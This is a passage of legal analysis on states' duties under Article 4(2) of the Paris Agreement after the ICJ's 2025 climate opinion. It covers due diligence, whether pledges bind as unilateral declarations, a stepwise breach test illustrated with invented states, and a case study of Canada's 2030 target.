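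Rajamani accepts that the Agreement, read in context, limits what states may pledge, and considers the Court's defence of that conclusion robust. But it matters which clause the limits come from. If the first sentence of Article 4(2) imposes an obligation of result to make an adequate pledge, a government that did its best but pledged too little is in breach. If the limits come from Article 4(3), the government need only make its utmost effort to pledge as much as it can.

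The Court leans towards the second answer. In paragraphs 245 and 246 it applies due diligence to the preparation of pledges, although it also writes that parties must "ensure" that their pledges meet the Agreement's requirements. The most coherent reading is that a party breaches a duty of result if it makes no pledge, and a duty of conduct if its pledge is weak.

### Whether a pledge can bind as a unilateral declaration

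Mayer argued in 2018 that a pledge may also bind a state independently of the treaty. A state can create obligations for itself by a unilateral declaration, a public statement made with the intention of being bound. If an NDC is such a declaration, its wording determines what the state owes. A state that declared it would cut its emissions by 40% would owe that result, even though Article 4(2) requires only effort. It might also owe other things promised in the same document, such as passing a particular law.

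The leading authority is the Court's 1974 judgment in *Nuclear Tests*. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and several ministers publicly announced that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. The Court held that these statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide.

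The Court's criteria were as follows:

1. The state must intend its statement to bind it. This is the decisive condition.
2. It must make the statement publicly, through someone with authority to speak for it.
3. No other state needs to reply, accept or give anything in return, and the statement can be oral or written.
4. If the statement would limit the state's freedom of action, a court should interpret it restrictively.

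The Court based the rule on good faith. Other states may trust such a statement and are entitled to require the state that made it to respect it.

Climate pledges easily meet the second criterion, because governments submit them officially and anyone can read them in the registry. The third poses no obstacle either. Intention is harder to establish, and the pledges differ on it. The European Union's first pledge referred to a "binding target", the sort of language Mayer's argument needs. But the EU also makes targets binding under its own law, so the phrase need not mean that it was promising the result to other states. The United States, in its first pledge, submitted in March 2015, described what it "intends to achieve", a cautious phrase that also appears in the treaty adopted that December.

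Minnerop's theory is more ambitious and depends less on the wording of each pledge. She calls NDCs "prescribed qualified unilateral acts". They are "prescribed" because the treaty requires states to make them, and "qualified" because the treaty's rules and the global stocktake progressively narrow what states may put in them.

She separates the legal form of an act from its content. By joining the Agreement, a state accepted a legal duty to submit a pledge, and she thinks it would be contradictory to fulfil that duty with a document it did not mean to be bound by. The state can still decide what the pledge contains. Good faith then protects other states, which see the pledge in the registry and rely on it.

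Other treaties also require or invite states to make individual commitments. A state that joins the Ramsar Convention on wetlands must designate at least one wetland for protection. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, members list the markets they will open to foreign firms. These lists are binding and form an integral part of the treaty, whereas Paris Agreement pledges are recorded in a registry outside the treaty.

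Minnerop also argues that if the rules on accounting for pledges are binding, the pledges cannot be merely political. This does not follow. A company can have a legal duty to report its sales accurately against a published forecast without having a duty to meet the forecast.

Even if Minnerop is right that every NDC is a legally binding act, a state would not necessarily be obliged to achieve its target. She accepts that a state defines the scope of its own pledge and may limit its legal effect. A pledge to "strive for" a 40% cut might be a binding unilateral act that creates only a duty to strive.

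The main objection to both theories is that states chose the treaty's wording to avoid binding themselves to their targets. In 2013 they agreed to call their pledges "contributions" because many thought "commitments" implied that the pledges would be binding. Two years later they wrote "intends" and "with the aim of" into Article 4(2).

The United States had a particular reason to insist on this. Werksman explains that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval only if the Agreement fell within his foreign policy powers, added only what was needed to implement the 1992 convention, and could be carried out under existing American law. Nobody was sure where these limits lay, but a duty to achieve the American target seemed to exceed them. It would be strange if Obama had avoided that duty in the treaty and then accepted it by submitting the pledge it required.

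Minnerop replies that the 2013 decision left the question open, because it used the word "contributions" "without prejudice" to their legal nature. Minnerop adds that under the Vienna Convention, negotiating history is only a supplementary means of interpreting a treaty.

The first reply has some force, but the second does not help her much. The restriction on negotiating history applies to interpreting treaties, whereas a court deciding whether a unilateral statement is binding looks at all the circumstances in which the state made it. Minnerop herself counts treaty negotiations among those circumstances. The negotiating history is therefore central evidence of what a state intended when it submitted its NDC, even though it is only a secondary aid in interpreting Article 4(2).

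The later *Frontier Dispute* case (1986) strengthens the objection. A chamber of the Court held that a statement by Mali's president had not bound Mali to accept the findings of a mediation commission, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made a formal agreement if they had wanted to be bound. France, by contrast, was addressing the whole world in 1974 and had no obvious treaty partner. Parties to the Paris Agreement are closer to Mali's position, because they could have promised in the treaty to achieve their targets but promised to pursue them instead.

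The 2025 opinion does not settle whether pledges might also be unilateral declarations. The Court was interpreting the treaty when it wrote that Article 4(2) does not require a guarantee, and it did not consider the question in its discussion of pledges. It also described its list of relevant law as not exhaustive. New Zealand's High Court remarked in 2017 that an NDC is not binding in international law, but a national court's view on this carries limited weight.

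Mayer's argument is therefore possible in principle but unlikely to succeed against an ordinary NDC. Submitting a pledge because Article 4(2) requires one is weak evidence that a state meant to take on more than Article 4(2) demands. A claimant would need more explicit evidence, such as a statement in the pledge that the state accepts an international legal obligation to reach the target, or a separate public undertaking to that effect by its head of government.

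## What due diligence requires and how strict it is

Due diligence determines how hard a state must try to achieve its climate pledge (NDC). The Paris Agreement never uses the term, so when the International Court of Justice set out the standard in 2025, it drew on earlier cases about a genocide, a pulp mill, seabed mining and the effect of greenhouse gases on the oceans.

### The cases behind the standard

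In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys from the town of Srebrenica. Bosnia's case against Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, included these killings. The International Court of Justice found that the authorities in Belgrade had not ordered or controlled them. It also cleared Belgrade of complicity, which requires knowledge that a genocide is planned or under way. The Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the massacre only shortly before it began, and Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the decision in time (International Court of Justice 2007, para. 423).

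The International Court of Justice still found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. This is a duty of conduct, which requires a state to employ "all means reasonably available" to it, according to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). Serbia had more influence over the killers than any other government because of its close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serb army. It could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide, yet it did nothing, and the Court did not accept its claim that it had been powerless.

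What a state must do therefore depends on its capacity to influence events, which the court linked to distance and political ties, among other things (paragraph 430). Bosnia had to show only that Serbia had means that might have helped prevent the massacre and manifestly failed to use them, not that Serbia could have stopped it. In the same paragraph, the court ruled out the defence that a state's efforts would have been futile, since several states acting together might have succeeded. This matters for climate change, where almost any government can say that its own cuts would make little difference.

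The 2007 judgment is more lenient than the 2025 opinion in two respects. Under the judgment, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place and the state's failure was manifest. The Court attached neither condition to the duty to pursue domestic climate measures.

In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to pollution in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river, which it shares with Argentina, and one began operating in 2007. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission before approving such a project. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, Uruguay issued environmental permits without informing the commission and authorised construction before its negotiations with Argentina had ended.

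The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached these procedural duties. It rejected Argentina's complaints about pollution by eleven votes to three, because the evidence did not show that Uruguay had lacked diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. The Court considered its declaration of the procedural breach a sufficient remedy and ordered neither compensation nor the dismantling of the mill.

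Later courts repeat the judgment's wording. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Due diligence requires both suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them. Before approving a project that may cause serious harm across a border, a state must assess the environmental effects and think carefully about the technology the project will use.

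A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS called due diligence "a variable concept" in paragraph 117 of its opinion. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, so a state must supervise a company that extracts minerals more closely than one that is only prospecting for them. Measures that were once diligent enough can also become inadequate as knowledge changes.

Older mining regulations on one type of deposit referred to the "best technology" available to the company, whereas newer regulations on another type required "best environmental practices". The Chamber suggested reading the older regulations in light of the newer ones. On that approach, a government's duty can become stricter without anyone amending the text it accepted.

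In May 2024 ITLOS, this time sitting as a full tribunal, gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of a commission of small island states. The opinion was unanimous (Cheigh 2024, *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*). The tribunal read the general duty to protect the sea as covering "any type of harm or threat" (quoted in a legal memorandum by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity). States therefore owe diligence over greenhouse gases that warm and acidify the oceans, even if each source is insignificant on its own. The International Court of Justice relied on this opinion a year later when it called the standard for climate change "stringent".

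### The seven elements of diligence

In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court listed seven elements that help determine what diligence requires (paragraphs 280 to 300). Some are tasks, such as assessing risks, while others, such as a state's capabilities, mainly affect how much the state must do.

| Element | What a state must do | What raises or lowers the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures (paras. 281–282) | Regulate public and private emitters, monitor them and enforce the rules | Higher when harm is more probable or more serious |
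| Scientific and technological information (283–286) | Seek out and analyse the evidence, and use readily available technology | Higher as evidence becomes firmer; lower if the state cannot obtain or act on it, or the technology is too costly for it |
| International rules and standards (287–289) | Take account of current standards, including non-binding ones | Higher as standards tighten |
| Capabilities (290–292) | Use the means it has | Higher as the state grows richer; lower if resources are scarce, but never zero |
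| Precaution (293–294) | Act on plausible signs of risk without waiting for certainty | Higher when the possible damage is serious or irreversible |
| Risk assessment (295–298) | Assess how activities under its jurisdiction may affect the climate | Higher for particularly significant projects, which need their own assessment |
| Notification and consultation (299) | Warn and consult other states in good faith where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures | Higher when an activity significantly affects collective efforts |

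The Court requires effective monitoring and enforcement, so a government that limits emissions from cement works but employs no inspectors has met only part of its duty. A government must also actively seek the information it needs to judge the risk, and ignorance is no excuse if it fails to do so. This is not much of a burden for climate change, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, publishes reports that the Court treats as the best available science.

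The element on standards means that non-binding documents can affect a binding duty. Many decisions that governments adopt at the annual climate conferences create no obligations by themselves, but a judge may use them to work out what a diligent state would have done. Some governments would object that they accepted those texts only because they were not binding. Under the Court's wording, a state must take standards "into consideration", so it could presumably depart from one if it had a good reason and another way of reducing the risk.

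On capabilities, the Court expects more of developed states but declined to sort countries into two fixed groups. A state's duty becomes more demanding as its economy grows, and limited means never justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Seabed Chamber had been warier of such differences. It accepted that precaution could demand more of developed states, but held that all states that sponsor mining companies owe the same general duty, because companies might otherwise set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. Climate change raises the same concern, since a steelmaker can move to a country with laxer rules, but the Court did not address it when it discussed capabilities.

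Precaution adds little to the case for cutting greenhouse gases, because the science is no longer in serious doubt. It matters more for an activity whose effects scientists cannot yet estimate, such as fertilising the ocean so it absorbs more carbon. Both the Chamber and the Court said a state fails to exercise diligence if it disregards "plausible indications" of risk.

States may assess most sources of emissions through general procedures, so a new petrol station would not need a climate study of its own. A large coal mine probably would, and the Court suggested that such a study might cover downstream effects, which for a mine would include burning the coal. The duty to notify can extend to changes of policy, and the Court mentioned policies on exploiting resources linked to emissions. A government that plans to open a major oil basin might therefore have to consult other states first.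 It is less clear which states it would consult, because emissions from an oil basin affect every country, whereas Uruguay had one neighbour to inform.

### What "stringent" and "reasonably capable" add

Due diligence normally depends on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances. But the Court held in paragraph 137 that a judge can also set a general level of diligence for a type of risk when its character is well enough known. Climate change meets this condition because science has "indisputably established" the risk, all states contribute to it, and it is urgent. The Court set the general level at "stringent" in paragraph 138 and called for heightened vigilance and prevention. A state's own circumstances then determine what that level requires of it.

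Paragraph 254 applies the same standard to the domestic measures a state takes to pursue its pledge. The Court's reason there was the IPCC's finding that the risks and damage grow with every increment of warming. If so, a government cannot dismiss the last few percentage points of its pledge, because missing them does more harm.

Even under a stringent standard, a state does not guarantee the result. The Court gave no measure of stringency, such as a share of national income that a state must spend. The stringency of the standard will probably matter most when a government offers an excuse. A judge applying a stringent standard should be slower to excuse a state because a ministry was short of staff or a law had to wait until after an election.

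The requirement in paragraph 253 that a state's measures be "reasonably capable" of achieving its pledge resembles the Seabed Chamber's test of "reasonably appropriate" measures. Because the state guarantees no result, it makes sense to judge the measures by what the government knew or should have known at the time. Suppose a government pledges to cut emissions by 40% and adopts a carbon tax and a building code that sound forecasts predict will achieve this. If a war then cuts off its gas supply and it burns coal for two winters, its original measures were still reasonably capable of achieving the pledge. The measures would not have met this standard if the forecasts had predicted a cut of only 20%.

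This test is hard to reconcile with the formula "all the means at its disposal", which the Court also applies to the Paris Agreement. Under the test, a government that needs only a carbon tax to meet its modest pledge could adopt the tax and stop. The formula, read literally, would oblige that government to keep spending money on emission cuts until it had none left.

The second reading fits Article 4(2) better, because the clause requires a state to aim to achieve its own pledge but does not require it to do more. "All the means" then matters when the state's measures begin to fall short. If the state can see this and has further means of correcting it, it must use them. The 2007 formula, "all means reasonably available", avoids the absurdity of the literal reading, and the Court quoted it with approval in 2025.

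### The treaty duty and the customary duty

Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, requires each state to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state that faithfully pursues a weak pledge may still breach this duty.

| | Duty to pursue a pledge | Duty to prevent significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement | Customary international law |
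| Who owes it? | Parties to the Agreement | All states |
| What must the effort aim at? | The objectives of the state's own NDC | Preventing significant harm to the climate system and the rest of the environment |
| When does it apply? | When the state has an NDC to pursue | When there is a risk of significant harm |

The customary duty goes back to a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes from a smelter near their border. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes to another state. Some governments told the Court that the duty still covered only direct harm of this kind, and not climate change, which results from countless emissions around the world. The Court disagreed. It had already said in 1996 that states must respect the environment beyond their borders, and it held that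 many activities can together create a risk of significant harm even if no single one does.

The same elements of diligence apply to both duties because both require effort, not a guaranteed outcome. In either case a judge has to ask what the state knew, what it could have done and whether it enforced its rules. The Court also uses the climate treaties to help determine what custom requires, and custom to help interpret the treaties. It therefore referred back to its summary of the customary elements when it explained what measures a state must take to pursue its pledge.

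The treaty and custom can still lead to different answers because they require states to aim at different things. A rich country that pledges a 5% cut and adopts measures capable of delivering it might satisfy the second sentence of Article 4(2) but breach custom. The Court considered that full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties "suggests" substantial compliance with custom, but it did not treat the first as proof of the second. Full compliance includes making an adequate pledge, so this country could not rely on that presumption.

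A state that leaves the Paris Agreement ends its duty under the treaty but not its duty under customary international law. According to paragraph 315, a state outside the climate treaties may still meet its customary duty by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet the customary standard. Leaving could therefore make a government's legal position harder to defend, although another state could challenge that position only in a court with jurisdiction.

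### Is the standard too vague to bind?

Mayer doubts that anyone can readily say whether a state's efforts were adequate, and the courts' statements lend some support to that doubt. The Seabed Chamber wrote that due diligence "may not easily be described in precise terms", and the International Court of Justice conceded that applying its elements may be "a complex operation". A critic could add that a state cannot plan to meet a standard that keeps changing with science, technology and non-binding decisions.

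The Court replies in paragraph 300 that whether a risk exists and how each element applies "should be determined objectively". A government therefore cannot clear itself by showing that it sincerely thought it had done enough. This answers the complaint that each state would judge itself, but it doesn't answer Mayer's, because two careful judges could look at the same evidence objectively and disagree about whether a diligent state would have closed its coal plants by 2030 or by 2035.

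A rule can be vague in this way and still be binding. Drivers must take reasonable care, and courts convict or acquit them without a complete list of careless acts. Some cases are close, but a driver who reads a newspaper at the wheel is clearly careless. Due diligence also has clear cases. The International Court of Justice did not need a more precise standard to find Serbia in breach, because Serbia had done nothing to prevent a massacre by forces it could influence.

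The objection has more force when a government has done something and the dispute is about whether it did enough. In the pulp mill case, the Court readily identified the steps that Uruguay had skipped but would not infer a lack of diligence from Argentina's evidence about pollution. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that inaction and missed procedures are easier to prove than inadequate policies. This is a serious limitation for climate change, where the usual complaint is that a government's policies are too weak. A stringent standard may make that complaint easier to win, but the 2025 opinion gives little indication of how, since the Court was not judging any particular state.

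### The International Law Commission's current work

The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence across international law as a whole. According to its official guide, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), it added the topic to its programme in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for later reports. On her website page *International Law Commission*, Ridings writes that the survey demonstrates a shift in how lawyers understand due diligence, and that she considers the 2025 climate opinion particularly relevant to the concept today.

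In July 2026 the Commission debated the report, including whether due diligence is an independent principle or only a way of measuring compliance with other duties. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, proposed separating three ideas that courts have often conflated. The first is the broad rule that a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. The second is the duty to prevent significant harm, which applies that rule to the environment. The third is due diligence, the standard for judging whether a state has fulfilled that duty. His scheme is close to the Court's approach in 2025.

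In 2001 the Commission adopted draft articles on hazardous activities, under which a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm or minimise the risk of it, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recalls in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*. Oyarzábal warned that if the new project equated due diligence with preventing such harm, the Commission would risk reducing due diligence to what the 2001 articles already cover.

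He was also cautious about using environmental law as a model for other fields. Environmental cases have produced the most detailed practice, but some of their requirements may not transfer without distortion. The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, set up a study group on due diligence but discontinued it because, by his account, the group found no workable method for comparing fields. Anyone who wants to apply the Court's seven elements to a different kind of risk therefore has to justify each one.

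The members again weighed flexibility against certainty. Three of them had raised the differing abilities of states, and Oyarzábal agreed that the standard should take these into account, provided it did not become completely relative. He defended flexibility because it lets a court consider the facts of each case and helps to fill gaps where treaties are general. But he wanted the Commission to give states clear guidance on the threshold of acceptable conduct, and he asked for the second report to be more prescriptive and less of a survey. The General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin considering the first report on 26 October 2026. Ridings plans to use examples of practice from states and international organisations in the second.

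## How to judge whether a state has breached its duty to pursue measures

A state's compliance with the second sentence of Article 4(2) depends on its efforts, not on whether its emissions match its climate pledge (NDC). The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion requires measures reasonably capable of achieving the pledge but gives no procedure for testing a particular state's measures. The six steps below put the Court's requirements into a workable order.

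### Six steps from the pledge to a finding

1. Fix the pledge. Find the version in the public registry and note its base year, its target year, the emissions it covers and any conditions. If the pledge is a range, such as 40% to 45%, the lower end is the safest basis for finding a breach.

2. List the measures. Separate the laws in force from those the government has only announced. Include rules for private companies, since the duty covers them too, and any policies that push emissions up, such as coal subsidies.

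3. Ask whether the measures were reasonably capable of meeting the pledge when the state adopted them. This requires a forecast from that time, with its assumptions and margin of error. The measures have to be adequate together, so it doesn't matter if each one is small.

4. Check enforcement. Look for inspections, penalties and money spent. A grant scheme that nobody applies for cuts no emissions.

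5. Ask what the state did once it knew, or should have known, that it was heading for a shortfall. A government cannot escape this step by ceasing to publish forecasts, because diligence includes seeking the information needed to judge the risk.

6. Weigh the excuses. Some show that the state made the required effort and failed anyway. Others try to explain why it did not make the effort.

At the fifth step, a government might try to close the gap by lowering its pledge. Article 4(11) of the Agreement lets a party adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Mayer (2024) infers in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard* that a party may not ordinarily lower its pledge.

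Emissions data are useful in this procedure only as evidence of effort. Mayer calls outcomes an "imperfect proxy" for it. A new technology can cut emissions without any help from the government, and expensive natural gas can keep coal plants running despite a serious policy to close them. A change in accounting methods can also make a target harder to meet. But effort is hard to measure directly. Comparing carbon prices is not enough, because many states rely on regulations that set no price, and the same price is a heavier burden on a poorer population. If a state misses its target by a wide margin, a judge should therefore examine the government's conduct closely, but the miss alone does not prove a breach.

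### Which excuses should count

The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, uses six dimensions to assess whether a climate policy is feasible: geophysical, technological, environmental, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. Mayer uses them to work out what a state can reasonably be expected to pledge, and they are just as useful for judging a state's excuses for falling short. A state also has other duties, including to protect human rights, so diligence cannot require it to spend everything on climate. A poor country that moved money from home insulation to hospitals during an epidemic would have a good excuse, at least for a year or two.

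Political opposition is a weaker excuse. If a government could plead that voters or protesters would not accept its measures, the duty would require only what the country was willing to do. Mayer compares political opposition to domestic law, which a state cannot use to justify breaching international law. But he allows some consideration of public acceptance, if only to keep democratic institutions working. The Swiss government, for example, communicated additional climate objectives in an updated pledge, then had to renounce them when voters rejected them in a referendum. Under Article 4(2), a government in that position should at least have to show that it looked for other measures the voters had not rejected.

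The general law of state responsibility also has a defence of *force majeure*, for an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to perform a duty. It will seldom matter here. A government that made the required effort has not breached a duty of conduct, even if a drought ruined the result, so it needs no defence. If the government never passed the necessary laws, a drought is unlikely to have made passing them impossible, so the defence would seldom apply.

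### Three invented states

Three invented states show how the procedure works. Their emissions are in millions of tonnes (Mt) a year.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting emissions | 700 Mt | 200 Mt | 700 Mt |
| Pledge | 40% cut, to 420 Mt | 10% cut, to 180 Mt | 40% cut, to 420 Mt |
| Measures | Laws that should bring emissions to 415 Mt | None | Laws that should bring emissions to 546 Mt |
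| What happens | A drought cuts hydropower and emissions end at 480 Mt | A recession brings emissions to 176 Mt | The state adds no measures, and the deadline is years away |
| Does it meet its pledge? | No | Yes | Too early to say |
| Likely finding | No breach, if it enforced its laws and responded to the drought | Breach | Breach before the deadline |

State A cut its emissions by 31%, well short of its pledge, but its laws were capable of achieving the pledge when it adopted them, so it passes the third step. A judge would still want to know how much of the 65 Mt difference between the forecast and the outcome came from the drought. If 50 Mt came from gas that A burned to replace hydropower, and the other 15 Mt came from factories that its inspectors never visited, A would have a problem at the fourth step, even though the drought caused most of the difference.

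It also matters how predictable the drought was and when it happened. If A has a severe drought every decade, it was careless to assume normal rainfall in the forecast, and a margin of 5 Mt was too thin. A government can do little about a drought in the final year, but if the reservoirs emptied four years earlier, it had time to build wind farms or tighten its other rules.

State B's emissions fell by 12%, beating its pledge, but B made no effort to reduce them. B is probably in breach because it promised to pursue measures, though its lawyers would say that the other parties received what they were promised. Its emissions will probably rise again when the economy recovers, because B has done nothing to keep them down. A court might only declare the breach, as the International Court of Justice did over Uruguay's missed procedures in the pulp mill case. If B already had a renewable energy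 law that its forecasters expected to bring emissions down to 180 Mt, it could count that law as a measure, even if it passed the law before making the pledge.

State C's forecast implies a cut of 22%, a little over half of what it pledged. Its own officials produced the figure, so C can hardly dispute it. The legal problem is that C knew its measures would leave its emissions 126 Mt above the pledged level and adopted no further measures. A judge need not wait for the deadline to rule, because later success would not show that C was making its best efforts now.

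France's highest administrative court took a similar approach under national law in 2021. It gave the French government ten months to devise stronger measures so that the country would meet its own long-term objectives, which were still years away (Mayer 2022, *The judicial assessment of states’ action on climate change mitigation*).

It is harder to say when C's breach begins. Finding a breach as soon as the forecast comes out would be unfair, because the government needs time to design a response. Ministers can tighten an existing regulation in months, whereas a new tax may take a year or more. A stringent standard should keep this period short. C could not reasonably wait until the final two years, since power stations and buildings last for decades and most measures take time to work.

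### Why nobody has to prove harm

The duty to prevent genocide works differently, because a state breaches it only if a genocide takes place. The duty to act arises earlier, as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk (International Court of Justice, 2007 judgment, paragraph 431). A state that does nothing about the risk is therefore not responsible for breaching this duty if no genocide follows.

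The Court relied on Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement requires a state to pursue measures and names no event to prevent, so the failure to pursue measures is itself the breach. Nobody has to show that State B's inaction warmed the planet, and State B's emissions in fact fell.

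A failure of this kind can also be a continuing breach, which under Article 14(2) of the same articles lasts as long as the state's conduct fails to conform to the obligation. If C adopted adequate measures three years late, it would end the breach but would still have been in breach for those three years. Harm matters if another state seeks compensation, because that state must then prove damage and show that the breach caused it.

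A state might try to apply the genocide rule to the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, since that is also a duty of prevention. The argument would help little on climate change, where the harm has already begun, but it would be more useful to a government facing a danger that has not yet materialised.

### The indicators method

The third and fifth steps leave a lot to the judge's discretion. Mayer suggested in 2026 that courts could make such assessments more manageable by using "a set of indicia", or indicators. He developed the idea for the customary duty of prevention, which is harder to assess because a court may have no agreed target.

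A court could calculate the state's fair share of global emission cuts. The Dutch Supreme Court effectively did this in the 2019 *Urgenda* case, when it held that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by 2020. Few courts have followed, mostly because they doubted that judges should set national targets or could balance climate policy against everything else a government has to do. Judge Nolte of the International Court of Justice made the same objection in a declaration attached to the 2025 opinion, arguing that deriving fixed targets from the customary duty alone would require courts "to engage in climate policy".

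Under the indicators method, the court starts with the steps it would expect from any diligent state. Mayer mentions a long-term strategy, medium-term targets, adequate policies for reaching them and measures consistent with those policies. He also includes specific legal duties, such as assessing the environmental effects of certain projects, and some non-binding standards that states have accepted. If a state repeatedly fails to take these steps, the court presumes that it is not exercising due diligence. The state can rebut the presumption with evidence that its efforts were adequate.

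The presumption would require the government to explain the gaps that a claimant points to. A state with no climate statute could answer, for instance, that its regulations and its publicly owned electricity company do the same job. Without the presumption, the claimant would have to show what a diligent government would have done in the state's circumstances, often without access to the state's models or internal papers.

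Mayer finds a precedent in a case that an association of older Swiss women brought against Switzerland. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights identified "critical lacunae" in Swiss climate policy, including the lack of a carbon budget or any equivalent limit on national emissions. The court concluded from these gaps that Switzerland was failing in its duty to protect private and family life, but it did not decide how many tonnes of emissions Switzerland should have cut.

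The method is still a proposal. Mayer says he is reading "between the lines" of the 2025 opinion, in which the International Court of Justice wrote that the elements of diligence offer guidance "individually and in combination". The Court did not mention a presumption, and a state with a lot at stake would certainly point this out.

It could work better for Article 4(2) than for custom, however. In his 2022 article, Mayer separates relatively simple cases, in which a court asks whether a state has taken a particular necessary step, from "holistic" ones, in which it must decide how much the state should do overall. Under Article 4(2) the state has already set the level in its pledge, so the court can concentrate on whether its conduct is consistent with that. Plausible indicators would include:

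- several forecasts in a row that show a shortfall, with no new measures in response
- announced measures that never enter into force
- the repeal of a major measure without a replacement
- no system for finding out whether measures work

A government could do well on a checklist like this by producing strategies and reports while its emissions stayed the same, so a court should give paperwork less weight than working measures. Mayer says it remains open which indicators courts should use and how much each should count.

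The choice could also distort the result. Much of the argument about climate duties concerns fossil fuels, and the Court said that granting exploration licences or subsidies for them may form part of a wrongful act. But about a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions come from other sources, such as deforestation, farming and waste, and in New Zealand and Ireland more than half do. Indicators about coal and oil would miss most of the problem in those two countries, so Mayer wants courts to look at all the main categories of emissions.

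### Canada's 2030 pledge

Canada is a good test of the procedure because its government publishes detailed forecasts and its official auditors have examined its climate policies several times. No international court has ruled on Canada's compliance with Article 4(2).

Canada has pledged to cut its emissions to 40% to 45% below their 2005 level by 2030. It emitted 759 Mt in 2005, so even a 40% cut requires emissions of no more than about 455 Mt. The latest official forecasts are in Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Greenhouse gas emissions projections*, updated in March 2026.

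| | Emissions in 2030 | Cut since 2005 | Above the 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the pledge | 455 Mt | 40% | None |
| Measures in place by November 2025 | 600 Mt | 21% | 145 Mt |
| Those measures plus others still under development | 546 Mt | 28% | 91 Mt |

Canada's figure happens to match State C's 546 Mt, but it depends on measures that Canada's governments have not yet fully implemented, whereas State C adds no measures.

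At the second step, a judge would have to work through the 149 measures the federal government reported in 2023. The judge would also have to be careful about which forecast to use, because the lower one includes policies that are not yet working. It also assumes that emissions will fall from 602 Mt in 2029 to 546 Mt in 2030, a drop of 56 Mt after one of only 7 Mt the year before. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the department estimated the effect of its farming and nature measures, about 12 Mt, for 2030 but not for earlier years, but the rest would still need explaining.

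The third step is more favourable to Canada if the judge considers the plan as it stood in 2023. According to The Canadian Press (2025), that year's forecast put 2030 emissions at 467 Mt, just 12 Mt above the target, assuming all the proposed regulations took effect. Canada could argue that its plan was nearly adequate at the time. A critic would reply that the plan still fell short of the target and that proposed regulations don't cut emissions until they take effect.

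The gap between today's forecasts and the target is larger than ordinary uncertainty can explain. When the department varied its assumptions about economic growth, population and fuel prices, forecast emissions for 2030 under existing measures ranged from roughly 581 to 620 Mt, after counting the contribution from land and forests. Canada could argue that the forecasts are conservative because the department's model handles disruptive new technology poorly and the forecasts leave out future policy changes, but a government cannot rely on measures it has not yet thought of.

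In *Shortcomings found in the implementation of financial measures*, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported problems with how all nine measures in its 2025 audit worked in practice. Few companies initially used the tax credits for clean technology, and the government lacked adequate systems for measuring results. The auditors have examined only 40 of the 149 measures since 2021, so the others may be better or worse.

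A later audit, in October 2026, examined a programme for low-carbon fuels. The programme is now expected to cut emissions by 80,000 tonnes, down from an initial estimate of 507,000, according to EconoTimes' *Canada’s Climate Audit Finds 2030 Emissions Target Further Out of Reach* (2026). The shortfall is evidence of poor delivery, but it does little to explain why Canada is so far from its target, because it is less than half of one percent of the smaller gap in the table.

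The fifth step is probably the hardest for Canada, because it has known about the shortfall for years:

- In 2023 the auditor general found the plan insufficient because the government had delayed key measures or not prioritised them, as Reuters' *Canada’s emissions reductions unlikely to meet 2030 target, auditor general says* reported.
- A year later, Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 7—Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act* (2024) described implementation as still "insufficient" to meet the target.
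- In November 2025 parliament's independent budget analyst published its own estimate of the gap, in Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Estimating Canada’s 2030 Emissions Gap* (2025). Between 2025 and 2030, the Parliamentary Budget Officer calculated, Canada could emit 221 to 289 Mt more in total than the government's planned pathway allows.
- In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said that emissions over the next few years would be higher than the forecasts, which already showed a miss, according to The Canadian Press' *All signs show Canada can’t meet its Paris target* (2026).

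Over the same period, governments in Canada weakened several policies. A study by the Canadian Climate Institute, a research organisation, described "a slackening of policy effort" (reported in Lethbridge News Now, 2026). Ottawa had ended the consumer carbon price and funding for green home retrofits, and had cancelled a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Alberta and Saskatchewan had weakened their carbon prices for industry. In September the institute estimated that Canada, on its current path, would be "lucky" to reach its 2030 target by 2050 (Canadian Climate Institute, *2030 target and net zero*, 2026).

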